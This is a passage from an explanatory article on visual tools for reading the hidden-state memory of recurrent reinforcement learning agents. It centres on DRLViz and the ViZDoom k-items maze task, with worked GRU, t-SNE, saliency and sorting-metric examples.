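# Reading the memory of recurrent reinforcement learning agents with visual tools

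## What does a recurrent agent remember, and why is its memory hard to read?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation of its surroundings and chooses an action, and a simulator returns a number called the reward. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called its policy. One run from the start to success, failure or timeout is an episode, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward per episode. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the policy, and training changes the network's weights.

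A single observation often lacks information the agent needs to choose well, a problem called partial observability. A common remedy is a recurrent network, which feeds a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, from each step into the next. This vector serves as the agent's memory. Training shapes it only for reward, regardless of whether a person could understand it. Researchers have therefore built interactive displays for inspecting a trained agent's memory. Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf (2019) presented one such display, *DRLViz*, to experts who build these agents.

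### A task that calls for memory

The agent in the DRLViz study moves through ViZDoom, a research simulator based on the game Doom. Beeching, Wolf and colleagues (2019) designed its task in *Deep Reinforcement Learning on a Budget* as a low-compute stand-in for the problems a household robot faces. The agent must collect k items in a maze in a fixed order. With k = 4, the order is green armor, red armor, health pack, soul-sphere (a blue globe). The simulator places the walls, the items and the agent at random at the start of each episode. Collecting the right item gives a reward of +0.5, while collecting a wrong one gives −0.25 and ends the episode. Each step gives −0.0001, and an episode lasts at most 525 steps. Beeching and colleagues give the limit as 2,100 because they count simulator steps, and the agent decides only on every fourth.

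A perfect episode is thus worth just under 2. An agent that wanders for all 525 steps and touches nothing loses only 0.0525, so the step penalty gives it little reason to hurry. The discount factor gives it more reason, because training multiplies a reward by 0.99 for every step of delay. An item 100 steps away counts for about 0.18 instead of 0.5.

The agent sees a 90-degree view with unlimited depth and has no map. When the health pack is straight ahead, moving forward earns half a point if the agent already has the red armor and is fatal if it does not. A policy that uses only the current image cannot be right in both cases.

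The standard formal model of such a situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition rule $P(s' \mid s, a)$, a reward function $R$, a set of observations $\Omega$, an observation rule $O(o \mid s)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$. In the maze, the state consists of the layout, the agent's position and the items already collected. The agent never receives this state, only an observation $o$, which is a single picture.

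There is a known answer to the question of what an ideal agent should carry forward. It is the belief, a probability for every possible state given all past observations and actions. After each step, Bayes' rule updates it:

$$b_t(s') \propto O(o_t \mid s') \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a_{t-1})\, b_{t-1}(s)$$

The sum predicts where the last action has led, and the first factor corrects the prediction with the new observation. An agent that keeps the belief can discard the rest of its history without loss. Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) build on this classical result in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*. But the exact calculation is usually intractable, so agents learn an approximate summary instead, as Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*.

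The summary an agent learns may differ from the belief. In the maze, the agent must remember how far it has got in the order of items. It would also help to remember where it has passed items that it will need later, but an agent that searches afresh for every item can still finish, and it loses little reward for being slower. So one cannot deduce from the task what the agent's memory contains.

Beeching and colleagues looked inside a trained agent on a related task, in which the agent must collect red or green items depending on the color of a fixed object at the center of the maze. In the episode they show, the hidden state changed abruptly at step 21, when the object first came into view. They described many of its elements as "boolean flags" that switched on or off at that moment. They also plotted 2,000 hidden states from 100 episodes in two dimensions using t-SNE, which tends to place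 similar vectors close together. The points fell into three groups, which they matched to exploring, collecting red and collecting green. This is good evidence that the memory held the color, but weaker evidence about any particular flag, because a lot changes when a large colored object comes into view, and the timing of a flag's switch doesn't show that the agent later used it.

### One step through the network

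The k-items agent of Jaunet and colleagues turns a picture into an action in four stages. The simulator first renders the view as a color image of 112 by 64 pixels, or 21,504 numbers. Three convolutional layers, which slide small learned filters across the image, reduce it to 32 grids of 10 by 4, and another layer turns those 1,280 numbers into a feature vector. The recurrent part then combines the features with the previous hidden state to produce a new hidden state of 128 numbers, called memory elements. A last layer converts these into probabilities for five actions: forward, left, right, forward-left and forward-right. The trained agent always takes the most probable action, although during training it sometimes takes a less probable one to explore.

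The picture thus affects the action only through the 128 elements, and so does any item the agent saw earlier.

Beeching and colleagues used the same kind of network as a baseline. On mazes not seen in training, its return, scaled for the number of items, was 0.93 with two items, 0.86 with four, 0.52 with six and 0.08 with eight. This design therefore works well only up to about four items. Beeching and colleagues trained their agents on 200 million observations, whereas Jaunet and colleagues report 5 million frames for theirs, so the benchmark's scores do not apply to the agent in DRLViz.

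The recurrent part is a gated recurrent unit, or GRU. In the notation of Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, with $x_t$ for the incoming features and $h_{t-1}$ for the old hidden state, it computes

$$z_t = \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1})$$

$$r_t = \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1})$$

$$\tilde h_t = \tanh\big(W x_t + U(r_t \odot h_{t-1})\big)$$

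$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde h_t$$

The $W$s and $U$s are matrices of learned weights, $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element. The third line computes a candidate $\tilde h_t$, a proposed new value for each element of the hidden state. The reset gate $r_t$ controls how much of the old memory enters the candidate. The update gate $z_t$ then mixes the old value with the candidate, so that an element stays the same if its gate is 0 and is fully replaced if its gate is 1. Since the hidden state normally starts at zero and $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1, every element stays within that range for the whole episode.

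A single element shows how this works as storage. If the element starts at −0.9, its candidate is 0 and the update gate stays constant at $z$, each step multiplies the value by $1 - z$, so after $n$ steps it is $-0.9\,(1 - z)^n$. After 50 steps, the element has faded to about −0.33 with $z = 0.02$, but only to about −0.86 with $z = 0.001$. Over a full episode of 525 steps, the first loses almost all of its value, while the second is still at about −0.53. A small difference in the gate can therefore determine whether an element covers only the last few seconds or can hold a fact until the timeout.

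Real gates change over time because the network recomputes them from every picture. If the gate of the second element jumps to 0.95 while the candidate is +0.9, the element goes from −0.86 to +0.81 in one step. We would therefore expect a GRU that records events to show long flat stretches with sudden jumps, though other causes can produce the same trace.

The update gate can work in the opposite direction in program code. Jaunet and colleagues wrote their models in the PyTorch library, and in its *GRU* documentation the update gate multiplies the old value, so a gate of 0.02 in the example above is 0.98 there.

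The other common recurrent unit, the long short-term memory or LSTM, keeps two vectors. A cell state $c_t$ does the storing, and the rest of the network receives a filtered version of it:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The forget gate $f_t$ and the input gate $i_t$ of an LSTM are independent, so it can add new content without discarding a proportional amount of old content, and a cell value can grow beyond 1. The output gate $o_t$ controls how much of the cell is visible. Chung and colleagues count this controlled exposure among the main differences between an LSTM and a GRU, which exposes its whole state at every step. A cell value of −1.47 behind an output gate of 0.05 appears in $h_t$ as −0.045, so the element looks idle even though the stored fact is intact. A display of an LSTM that omits the cell state can therefore miss facts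 that the agent is holding for later.

### Recurrent memory in current agents

Recurrent agents were in use well before DRLViz. In 2015, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026), Hausknecht and Stone gave a game-playing agent an LSTM in place of the stack of recent frames that such agents then used, and it coped better with partial observability. *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (Schlegel, Tkachuk and colleagues, 2023) called recurrent networks a mainstay of many applications. *Recurrent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chemotherapy Control under Partial Observability* (2026) applies them to simulated drug dosing. Its agents with and without memory perform about equally well when they receive the simulated patient's full state, but the recurrent ones do much better when the measurements are noisy and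 incomplete.

*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) names recurrent networks as the common choice in past work and lists structured state-space models and transformers among the more recent ones. A transformer keeps a record of earlier steps and, at each new step, computes how much weight to give each of them, an operation known as attention. It therefore doesn't have to compress the past into a small hidden state of fixed size, and training can process many time steps at once, which a GRU or an LSTM cannot do. However, the computation that attention requires grows with the square of the sequence length. Zhao and colleagues cite this growth, along with the lack of recurrence, as the reason transformers have had a more modest impact in reinforcement learning than elsewhere. Linear recurrent networks, which drop the nonlinearity from the hidden-state update,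 keep a compact memory and still train in parallel.

Shchendrigin and colleagues compared the designs on two families of tasks that require an agent to replace old information. In Endless T-Maze, each corridor begins with a cue, left or right, that applies only to the next junction. In Color-Cubes, the agent must reach a cube of a given color after the colors have disappeared. The table gives average success rates over ten training runs for an LSTM, the attention-based GTrXL and a network without memory.

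| Task | LSTM | GTrXL | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-maze, 1 corridor of random length up to 10 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| T-maze, 10 corridors of random length up to 10 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| T-maze, 10 corridors of fixed length 5 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Color-Cubes, 1 cube | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Color-Cubes, 3 cubes that may teleport | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The LSTM has a large lead in the mazes, but better memory may not be the reason. With one corridor (the first row), there is nothing to overwrite, yet the transformer still does little better than chance. Shchendrigin and colleagues suspect that the transformer trains unstably when rewards are rare. On the simple cube task, where rewards come at nearly every step, it does better than the LSTM. No agent solved the harder cubes. A GRU also solved many of the mazes, but it adapted less well than the LSTM to corridor lengths it had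 not trained on. Recurrent memory is therefore worth considering for some tasks, but the comparison doesn't support a general ranking.

### Why the numbers resist reading

A full-length episode of the k-items agent produces a record of 128 memory elements over 525 steps, or 67,200 numbers. The record is hard to read partly because it is so large, but mainly because the elements have no assigned meaning. Swapping elements 5 and 90, along with all the weights that lead into and out of them, would leave the agent's behavior unchanged. So would flipping an element's sign at every step and reversing the matching weights. An element's position and sign therefore carry no information by themselves, and two training runs that yield equally good agents can assign them quite differently.

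A recurrent memory can have readable elements. Zhao and colleagues construct one by hand in which each element corresponds to one possible state of the environment and holds a score that converts into a probability. Each update mixes the old value with new evidence much as a GRU does, but with fixed weights $1 - \delta$ and $\delta$. This construction requires the list of states and the rules of the environment in advance. An agent trained by reward is given neither, and it earns the same reward for a jumbled memory as for a readable one if both lead to the same actions.

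In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* (October 2026), Wang, He and Jin gave the recurrent units random weights and froze them, so training could change only the layers around them. In one of their GRU agents, this left 597,253 of 1,385,221 weights trainable. The frozen agents matched fully trained ones across a wide range of tasks, including some with image input, with modest losses in a few cases. An earlier study they cite found that frozen networks failed on tasks that required counting. Where the method works, random weights determine how each memory element responds to events, and the later layers learn to extract useful information from the combined responses. An agent can therefore remember well even when training has not shaped its memory elements to represent anything. This finding does not describe the DRLViz agent, which had a trained GRU and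 a much simpler output stage.

Strong activity is no guarantee of content either. Wang and colleagues work out a miniature GRU with two elements, whose update gates are fixed at one half. The first follows the incoming observations. The second obeys

$$w_t = \tfrac{1}{2} w_{t-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh(2 w_{t-1})$$

with no observation in the formula at all. If it starts at about 0.96 it stays there forever, whatever happens to the agent. In a colored display it would be the most conspicuous row of all, and it would contain nothing about the episode.

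Facts can also spread over many elements. The last layer of the k-items agent scores each action by a weighted sum of all 128 values. With equal weights, ten elements that each shift by 0.1 can change a score as much as one element that shifts by 1.0, but a person scanning the record will notice only the large shift. The recurrence spreads information further, because each element's next value may depend on the previous value of every other element.

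An agent's memory is also hard to read because a decision can depend on an informative event many steps earlier. Shchendrigin and colleagues measure the gap between the two as $\xi = t_r - t_e - \Delta t + 1$, where the event starts at step $t_e$ and lasts $\Delta t$ steps, and the decision falls at step $t_r$. If the soul-sphere is in view from step 40 to step 44 and the agent turns toward it at step 200, the gap is 156 steps. The picture at step 200 may show a bare wall, so an analyst has to look for the cause of the turn in the previous 199 pictures, with no indication of which one matters.

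Rewards do not narrow the search by much. The agent learned by an algorithm called advantage actor-critic (A2C), which trains a second output $V$ to predict the coming discounted reward $R_t$. With the hidden state written in for the state, it minimizes

$$L = -\log \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\,\big(R_t - V(h_t)\big) + \lambda\,\big(R_t - V(h_t)\big)^2$$

so that actions become more probable when they precede more reward than predicted. Take an agent that picks up the red armor at step 90. The 0.5 it earns adds 0.37 to the return credited to its action at step 60 and 0.22 to that at step 10, whether those actions helped or were a pointless detour. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and it confronts the analyst as well as the algorithm. The penalty for a wrong item falls on the step at which the agent touches it. The mistake may lie dozens of steps earlier, in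 a turn that cost nothing at the time.

Finally, the agent's own actions determine what it observes next. An agent that turns right sees a different picture from then on, whereas a program reading a text receives the same words whatever it computes. Schlegel and colleagues found that how a recurrent network takes in the agent's last action can greatly affect how well it learns, and noted that some earlier agents seem to leave the action out. The k-items agent also leaves it out. Its GRU receives the picture's features and the old hidden state, so any information about the last action has to come through those. An element that is active whenever the agent turns right might therefore record the turn, respond to the wall sliding through the picture, or help cause the turn. Recordings of a trained agent are poorly suited to separating these possibilities because it always takes its most probable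 action, so the same hidden state never occurs with two different actions.

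## How do the tools put the memory on a screen?

Visual tools for recurrent networks started with text, because an analyst can print the input beside the memory. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained LSTMs to predict the next character of Tolstoy's *War and Peace* and of the Linux kernel's source code. To find out what a single cell stored, they printed a passage and colored each character by the cell's value there, $\tanh(c)$, from red at −1 to blue at +1, so a cell that tracks quotations changes color at the quotation marks.

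Karpathy and colleagues found a cell that tracked quotes and several others that a person could interpret. Some switched on inside comments, and one grew stronger as the code's indentation deepened. Another started high on each new line and decayed with every character, so it tracked the line's length. The quote cell kept working through a passage of about 230 characters, although error signals during training reached back only 100. The researchers suspect that these cells developed on shorter passages and then generalized to longer ones.

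Coloring works for one cell at a time, and someone has to choose the cell and the passage. To view all cells at once, Karpathy and colleagues counted how often each gate was nearly shut (below 0.1) or nearly open (above 0.9). A cell whose forget gate is almost always open keeps its contents for a long time. But the count doesn't show what those contents are, and *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (2017) describes such results as hard to interpret.

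### Searching for a pattern

Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016), in *LSTMVis*, turned the inspection into a search. Their tool draws each cell as a line running across the text, with height for value. The user marks a phrase that seems interesting and sets a threshold $\ell$. The tool then selects every cell that stays at or above $\ell$ for the whole phrase. The user can also require the cells to be below $\ell$ just before or just after it. The selected cells, $S_1$, are a hypothesis in a form that a computer can look for elsewhere. For any other stretch of text, from position $a$ to position $b$, the tool collects

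$$S_2 = \{c : h_{t,c} \ge \ell \ \text{ for all } a \le t \le b\}$$

and ranks the stretches by how many cells $S_1$ and $S_2$ share. Where two stretches tie, the one with fewer extra cells comes first. If the user has selected cells 3, 17 and 40, a stretch with exactly those three cells on comes ahead of one with 3, 17, 40 and 52, and both come ahead of one with only 3 and 17.

The 50 best matches appear in a list, which the user can use to test a hypothesis about what the selected cells respond to. In a network trained on news text, selecting a noun phrase returned almost only noun phrases. A mixed list would have counted against the idea that those cells respond to noun phrases. Strobelt and colleagues still wrote that the tool "cannot confirm or deny" such a hypothesis. They then computed the on-off pattern for every noun and verb phrase in an annotated collection and plotted the patterns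 along their main directions of variation, where the two kinds of phrase separated.

The threshold misses cells that signal with negative values. With $\ell$ at 0.3, a cell that stays at −0.9 throughout a phrase counts as off and drops out of the selection, although the sign of an LSTM cell is as arbitrary as that of a GRU element. Single readable cells were also rare in text, apart from those for quotes, brackets and commas. They were more common in a network trained on 219,000 chords from pop and rock songs, where one cell could switch on at the start of a standard progression and off at its resolution. Strobelt and colleagues attribute this to the more regular structure of the music.

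### From text to agents

Readers need more context to interpret an agent's memory than a text network's. If a memory value jumps at step 40, the change might be related to the picture, the agent's position, its last action or an item it has just collected, so a tool has to make all of these available. Early displays of agents left most of them out.

Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, plotted the memory of maze agents with t-SNE. One of their mazes had a central corridor and four arms, with a goal hidden at the end of one arm for the length of an episode. The cell values of an agent with a single LSTM fell into four groups, one for each goal location. An agent with two stacked LSTMs produced two groups, each covering a pair of diagonally opposite arms. The agent reaches both arms in a pair by the same sequence of turns, so the groups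 matched the route but did not distinguish between the two arms. The plot shows how the memory as a whole is organized, but it does not connect either group to particular memory elements.

*DQNViz*, by Wang, Gou and colleagues, is an interactive system for examining an agent that plays the Atari game Breakout by moving a paddle left and right. It shows the whole course of training, the distribution of actions within one stage of training, replays of single games with rewards and random moves marked, and the filters of the convolutional layers. It does not show recurrent memory because the agent had none. Saldanha and colleagues (2019), in *ReLVis*, objected that the system was specialized to one environment with a small set of actions.

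### The DRLViz screen

Jaunet and colleagues developed DRLViz over seven months, in 12 meetings with three researchers who train agents. They began by watching how these researchers already worked. The researchers replayed videos of an agent, and sometimes they printed its internal values under some condition, such as an item being in view, and scanned the printout for odd numbers. Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf (2019), in *RLMViz*, had meanwhile tried an early version that placed timelines of memory and behavior side by side.

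DRLViz displays recordings of episodes that a trained agent has already played, 20 of them in the expert study. For every step, the recording stores the picture, the hidden state, the action probabilities, the agent's position and orientation, the items in view, the score and a saliency image. Each episode takes up about 30 megabytes. The user can go to any point in the recording, but cannot use the interface to change a memory element and see how the agent responds.

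The largest view is a heat map of the memory. Each column is one step and each row is one of the 128 elements. Orange means positive, blue means negative, and gray means near zero. A flag that flips from −0.86 to +0.81 appears as a blue stripe that turns orange and stays orange. Jaunet and colleagues kept the sign visible because an element's positive and negative values may lead to different decisions.

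Strobelt and colleagues had tried a heat map and abandoned it. They argued that people judge color less accurately than height, and that adjacent rows look related even though their order means nothing. They also found that heat maps scale badly as the number of rows grows. DRLViz uses a heat map despite the loss of accuracy because its thin rows leave space beneath the memory for other timelines on the same time axis. A user can look straight down from a change of color to see what happened at that step. Adjacent rows are also less misleading once the user has sorted them. Very long episodes and very large memories still don't fit on the screen.

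A chart beneath the heat map shows the action probabilities, stacked so that they always fill the full height. If the color for "right" fills the chart for 15 steps, the agent was turning right during those steps with a probability near 1. Other timelines show derived metrics that the tool computes from the simulator or from the agent's outputs. Beside the timelines, the tool shows the agent's current picture, a map of its path and a t-SNE plot of the hidden states. A triangle on the map marks where the agent is and which way it faces, and colored circles mark the items in its view.

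Moving a cursor along the time axis updates all of these views together. The user can also drag across an interval on the timeline, mark an area of the map, or draw a loop around a group of dots in the t-SNE plot. Each action selects a set of time steps, and the heat map shows only the matching columns. Suppose the agent passed one corner of the maze at steps 40 to 55 and again at steps 310 to 330. Marking that corner on the map leaves 37 of the 525 columns. A row with the same color on both visits might be related to the place, while a row that differs might reflect something the agent did in between. The heat map alone can't confirm either explanation.

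The user then sorts the rows with one of the formulas below and zooms in on those at the top. The order carries over to other episodes, so the user can check whether the same rows behave the same way in a new maze. The goal is to find a small set of elements that are associated with some behavior.

Jaunet and colleagues later added queries that combine conditions with AND and OR, so a user can ask for all steps at which the agent's health is high and an enemy is in view. They also let the user mark a square in the picture. The tool cuts that square out of every frame and lays the pieces side by side along the time axis, showing that part of the video as another timeline.

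### How t-SNE places the dots

Van der Maaten and Hinton introduced t-SNE in 2008 as a way to draw high-dimensional data on a plane. In DRLViz each dot is the hidden state of one step, a point in a space of 128 dimensions. t-SNE first converts the distances between these points into similarities. For steps $t$ and $s$ it computes

$$p_{s|t} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert h_t - h_s\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_t^2)}{\sum_{u \ne t} \exp(-\lVert h_t - h_u\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_t^2)}, \qquad p_{ts} = \frac{p_{s|t} + p_{t|s}}{2n}$$

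where $n$ is the number of points. The width $\sigma_t$ adapts to how crowded the surroundings of $h_t$ are, so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbors. The user sets this number, known as the perplexity. For the dots $y_t$ on the plane, a similar formula with a slower fall-off gives

$$q_{ts} = \frac{(1 + \lVert y_t - y_s\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{u \ne v} (1 + \lVert y_u - y_v\rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

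The algorithm starts from some arrangement of the dots and moves them step by step to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of similarities. *Hierarchical Learning for Maze Navigation* (2025), which applies t-SNE to a maze-solving network, gives the measure of mismatch as the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_{t \ne s} p_{ts} \log \frac{p_{ts}}{q_{ts}}$$

This measure penalizes separating close neighbors much more than placing dissimilar points together. A pair of close neighbors with $p = 0.01$ that ends up far apart on the plane, with $q = 0.001$, adds 0.023 to the sum. If we swap the two values, so that the plane shows a dissimilar pair close together, the pair's own term is only −0.002. The penalty for that mistake is indirect, because all the $q$s must add up to 1 and a larger $q$ for this pair leaves less for the others. The picture therefore mostly keeps neighbors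 together, but the gaps between separate groups are much less reliable.

Neighboring hidden states are usually close in time, because the hidden state often changes little from one step to the next. An episode therefore tends to form a thread of dots. A flag can break the thread, because a large change in one element can separate two states more than a slight drift in all of them. When one element goes from −0.8 to +0.8, it adds $1.6^2 = 2.56$ to the squared distance between the states before and after. If all 128 elements drift by 0.1, they add only 1.28 in total. Groups in the plot may therefore correspond to stages of the task.

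An analyst has to label the tasks, items and places, because the plot itself contains no information about them. *Hierarchical Learning for Maze Navigation* prints each dot's maze coordinates next to it. A DRLViz user selects a group of dots and replays its steps to see what they have in common.

### What a saliency map marks

The saliency overlay brightens the parts of the current picture to which the agent's output is most sensitive. There are two common ways to compute one, and Jaunet and colleagues cite a method of each kind. A gradient method calculates how much the output would change if a pixel became very slightly brighter or darker. A perturbation method blurs a small patch of the picture, runs the network again and compares the outputs, for example with

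$$S = \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert \pi(x) - \pi(x') \rVert^2$$

where $x$ is the original picture, $x'$ is the one with the blurred patch, and $\pi$ stands for the five action probabilities. Repeating this for patches all over the picture yields the map.

Suppose the agent faces a health pack and gives "forward" a probability of 0.8 and each of the other four actions 0.05. Blurring the health pack makes all five actions equally likely, at 0.2 each, which gives $S = 0.225$. Blurring a piece of wall lowers "forward" only to 0.78 and splits the remaining probability evenly among the other actions, which gives $S = 0.00025$. The health pack is then 900 times as bright as the wall.

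The saliency overlay only marks where a change to the image would change the agent's output. Jaunet and colleagues describe it as the agent's segmentation of the image, which overstates what it shows, since the map doesn't divide the picture into objects. It also can't show the influence of anything the agent saw earlier, because a saliency map for a single picture holds the previous hidden state fixed. When the agent turns toward a remembered soul-sphere, the map can only highlight some part of the wall in front of it.

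### Sorting the rows

The heat map initially lists the elements in the order in which the network happens to store them. A menu offers four formulas for sorting them, over the whole episode or over a selected interval. With $h_{t,i}$ for the value of element $i$ at step $t$, and $n$ for the number of steps, they are

$$\text{ACTIVATION}_i = \sum_{t=1}^{n} |h_{t,i}|, \qquad \text{CHANGE}_i = \sum_{t=1}^{n-1} |h_{t,i} - h_{t+1,i}|$$

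$$\text{STABLE}_i = \frac{1}{\text{CHANGE}_i}, \qquad \text{SIMILAR}_i = \left| \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} h_{t,i} - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t \in I} h_{t,i} \right|$$

where $I$ is an interval of $k$ steps that the user has chosen.

The formula for SIMILAR given here is a corrected version of the one in the table that Jaunet and colleagues published. In their table, the two sums stop one step early, at $n-1$ and $k-1$, but are still divided by $n$ and $k$, and the second sum uses a different letter for the element. These look like misprints. The name is also confusing, because the formula ranks highest the elements that differ most between the interval and the episode. The table describes a comparison with the steps outside the interval, while the formula uses the whole episode. Both versions rank the elements in the same order, because the difference from the whole episode is always $1 - k/n$ times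 the difference from the steps outside.

Three made-up elements over six steps show how much the choice of formula matters. Element A stays at 0.9, B switches once like a binary flag, and C fluctuates.

| Element | Values at steps 1 to 6 | ACTIVATION | CHANGE | STABLE | SIMILAR for steps 4 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 5.4 | 0 | infinite | 0 |
| B | −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 4.8 | 1.6 | 0.63 | 0.8 |
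| C | 0.3, −0.3, 0.3, −0.3, 0.3, −0.3 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 0.33 | 0.1 |

ACTIVATION puts A first, although A has the same value whatever happens. CHANGE puts C first, because it adds up every movement, including those that cancel out. Only SIMILAR puts B first. (With the misprinted formula, B would still lead with 0.67, but the constant A would score 0.15 and overtake C.)

CHANGE does worse in a long episode. An element's values lie between −1 and 1, so a flag that switches once can add at most 2 to its total. An element that jitters by 0.01 at every step reaches 5.24 over 525 steps. Sorting a whole episode by CHANGE can therefore rank a flag below rows that look almost constant.

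SIMILAR avoids this, but the user must already know roughly when the important event happened. In the example, B's score falls from 0.8 to 0.27 if the user picks steps 3 to 5, and every element scores zero if the user picks the entire episode. STABLE also works better on an interval. Neither A nor B changes between steps 4 and 6, so they tie for first. The user can then tell them apart by looking at the rest of the episode, where only B has another color. Two of the three experts who tried DRLViz preferred STABLE.

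A fifth option orders the rows with one-dimensional t-SNE, which places rows with similar histories next to each other. It uses absolute values, so it treats an element and its mirror image as similar. This suits a memory in which signs are arbitrary, but it also makes element B above look constant.

Later tools still use sorting. *Visual Analytics for RNN-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) ranks the cells of recurrent agents by several metrics to pick out the important ones.

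### Activations or gradients?

The formulas use only the values of the elements, which researchers call activations. None of them includes the agent's decisions, even though the published table describes the rows that ACTIVATION puts on top as the "elements most involved in decisions". Jaunet and colleagues considered showing gradients instead, which measure how much an action's probability would change if an element's value changed slightly.

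For the k-items agent, let $w_{a,i}$ be the weight of element $i$ in the score of action $a$, and $\pi_a$ the probability of that action. The gradient for element $i$ is then

$$\frac{\partial \pi_a}{\partial h_i} = \pi_a \Big( w_{a,i} - \sum_b \pi_b\, w_{b,i} \Big)$$

If an element has the same weight for all five actions, its gradient is zero. The element could stay at 0.9 for the whole episode, shown in the strongest orange, without directly affecting the choice of action. An element with a value near zero can have a large gradient if its weights for the actions differ. So a gradient display would distinguish elements that can affect the current action from those that are merely active.

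A heat map of these gradients would fade whenever the agent became confident. For example, if an element has weight 2 for "left" and 0 for every other action, the gradient is 0.5 when "left" has a probability of 0.5. When the probability rises to 0.99, the gradient drops to 0.02, although the element may be the reason the agent is almost sure of going left.

It also wouldn't show which elements store information for later. An element may hold a fact that the agent will use 100 steps from now but have no effect on the current action. To find the delayed effect, one has to follow the gradient back through the recurrence, from the later action to the earlier memory. The agent last saw the soul-sphere at step 44 and turned toward it at step 200, so the gradient would have to pass through 156 memory updates. This calculation is possible, but it gives a separate picture for every pair of steps,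 and it's hard to see how they would all fit on a screen.

Jaunet and colleagues chose activations because they wanted to follow an episode as one long sequence. They also argued that modern training methods such as weight decay, dropout and batch normalization make large activations very unlikely in unused features. This argument is weak when applied to their agent, because the training settings they list include none of the three. The miniature GRU of Wang, He and Jin also shows that a recurrent element can stay strongly active without recording anything.

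Another reason they gave was the quote cell of Karpathy and colleagues, which worked over longer distances than the gradient signal had covered in training. But after training, an analyst can compute gradients over as many steps as the computer's memory allows. The DRLViz agent updated its weights every 128 steps. If its gradients stopped at those boundaries, as gradients usually do, any element that holds a fact for 300 steps must have generalized beyond the span covered in training, as the quote cell did. An analyst could see this in the element's activation, or in a gradient computed after training over all 300 steps.

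Showing both would be better than showing either alone. Jaunet and colleagues agree, but they think doing so without making the interface too hard to use is still an open problem.

### Derived metrics

Sorting can find a row that changes at an interesting moment, but the row has no label. The derived metrics provide candidate labels. Most of these metrics come from the simulator, so they include facts that the agent never receives.

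| Metric | Range |
|---|---|
| Health of the agent | 0 to 100 |
| Item collected | marked at the step where it happens |
| Item in view | 0 or 1 |
| Direction of the item | −45 (left) to 45 degrees (right) |
| Variation of orientation | 0 to 30 degrees |
| Ambiguity of the decision | 0 (sure) to 1 (unsure) |

The user can drag any of these timelines up over the heat map and compare it with a row. An element that is orange whenever a health pack is in view, and gray otherwise, may be related to health packs. "In view" only means that the simulator places the item within the agent's 90-degree field of view. To see whether the convolutional layers picked it up, the user has to check the saliency overlay.

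Variation adds up the changes of direction over three consecutive steps. A single action turns the agent by at most 15 degrees, so the limit is 30. Jaunet and colleagues interpret high values as hesitation or turning around, and low values as a sign that the agent is lined up with its target, but they point out that an agent stuck against a wall also scores low.

Ambiguity is supposed to show how undecided the agent is. Jaunet and colleagues define it as $1 - V$, where $V$ is the variance of the action probabilities, and note that $V$ lies between 0 and 1. It does, but it never comes anywhere near 1. For $m$ actions with probabilities $p_a$,

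$$V = \frac{1}{m}\sum_a p_a^2 - \frac{1}{m^2}$$

which is largest when one action has probability 1. With five actions, the maximum is $\tfrac{1}{5} - \tfrac{1}{25} = 0.16$. An agent that is completely certain therefore has an ambiguity of 0.84, when it should have 0. Dividing by the maximum first would repair the scale.

| Action probabilities | $V$ | $1 - V$ | $1 - V/0.16$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0 |
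| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The other common definition of variance, which divides by $m - 1$ instead of $m$, only lowers the bottom of the range to 0.8. Unless the program rescales the values before drawing them, the whole curve lies in the top fifth of its axis, and a user who reads the values straight off the axis will think the agent is always unsure.

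Steps of the same episode can still be compared despite the error, because a less certain decision still gets a higher value. But the error does affect comparisons between agents. The data format that Jaunet and colleagues published with their code allows for eight actions, and a fully certain agent with eight actions would score 0.89.

Even on a corrected scale, a high value has to be read alongside the actions behind it. An agent in an open corridor may split its probability evenly between "forward" and "forward-right" because either will do. At a junction, it may be evenly split between "left" and "right" when the choice could decide whether it finds the next item in time. Both splits give a value of 0.63. The stacked chart of action probabilities distinguishes them by showing which two actions share the probability.

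## How does an expert get from a pattern to a hypothesis?

Jaunet and colleagues watched three researchers from two academic laboratories, all experienced in building reinforcement learning agents, use DRLViz. Each session lasted about an hour and began with a ten-minute demonstration on a simpler game, in which the agent stays alive by collecting health packs. The researcher then had 35 minutes to explore recordings of the k-items agent in 20 episodes with different starting positions and item locations. He explained aloud his thinking and what he wanted to see. Afterwards he filled in a questionnaire with open questions, such as which part of the tool was least useful, and talked through his answers.

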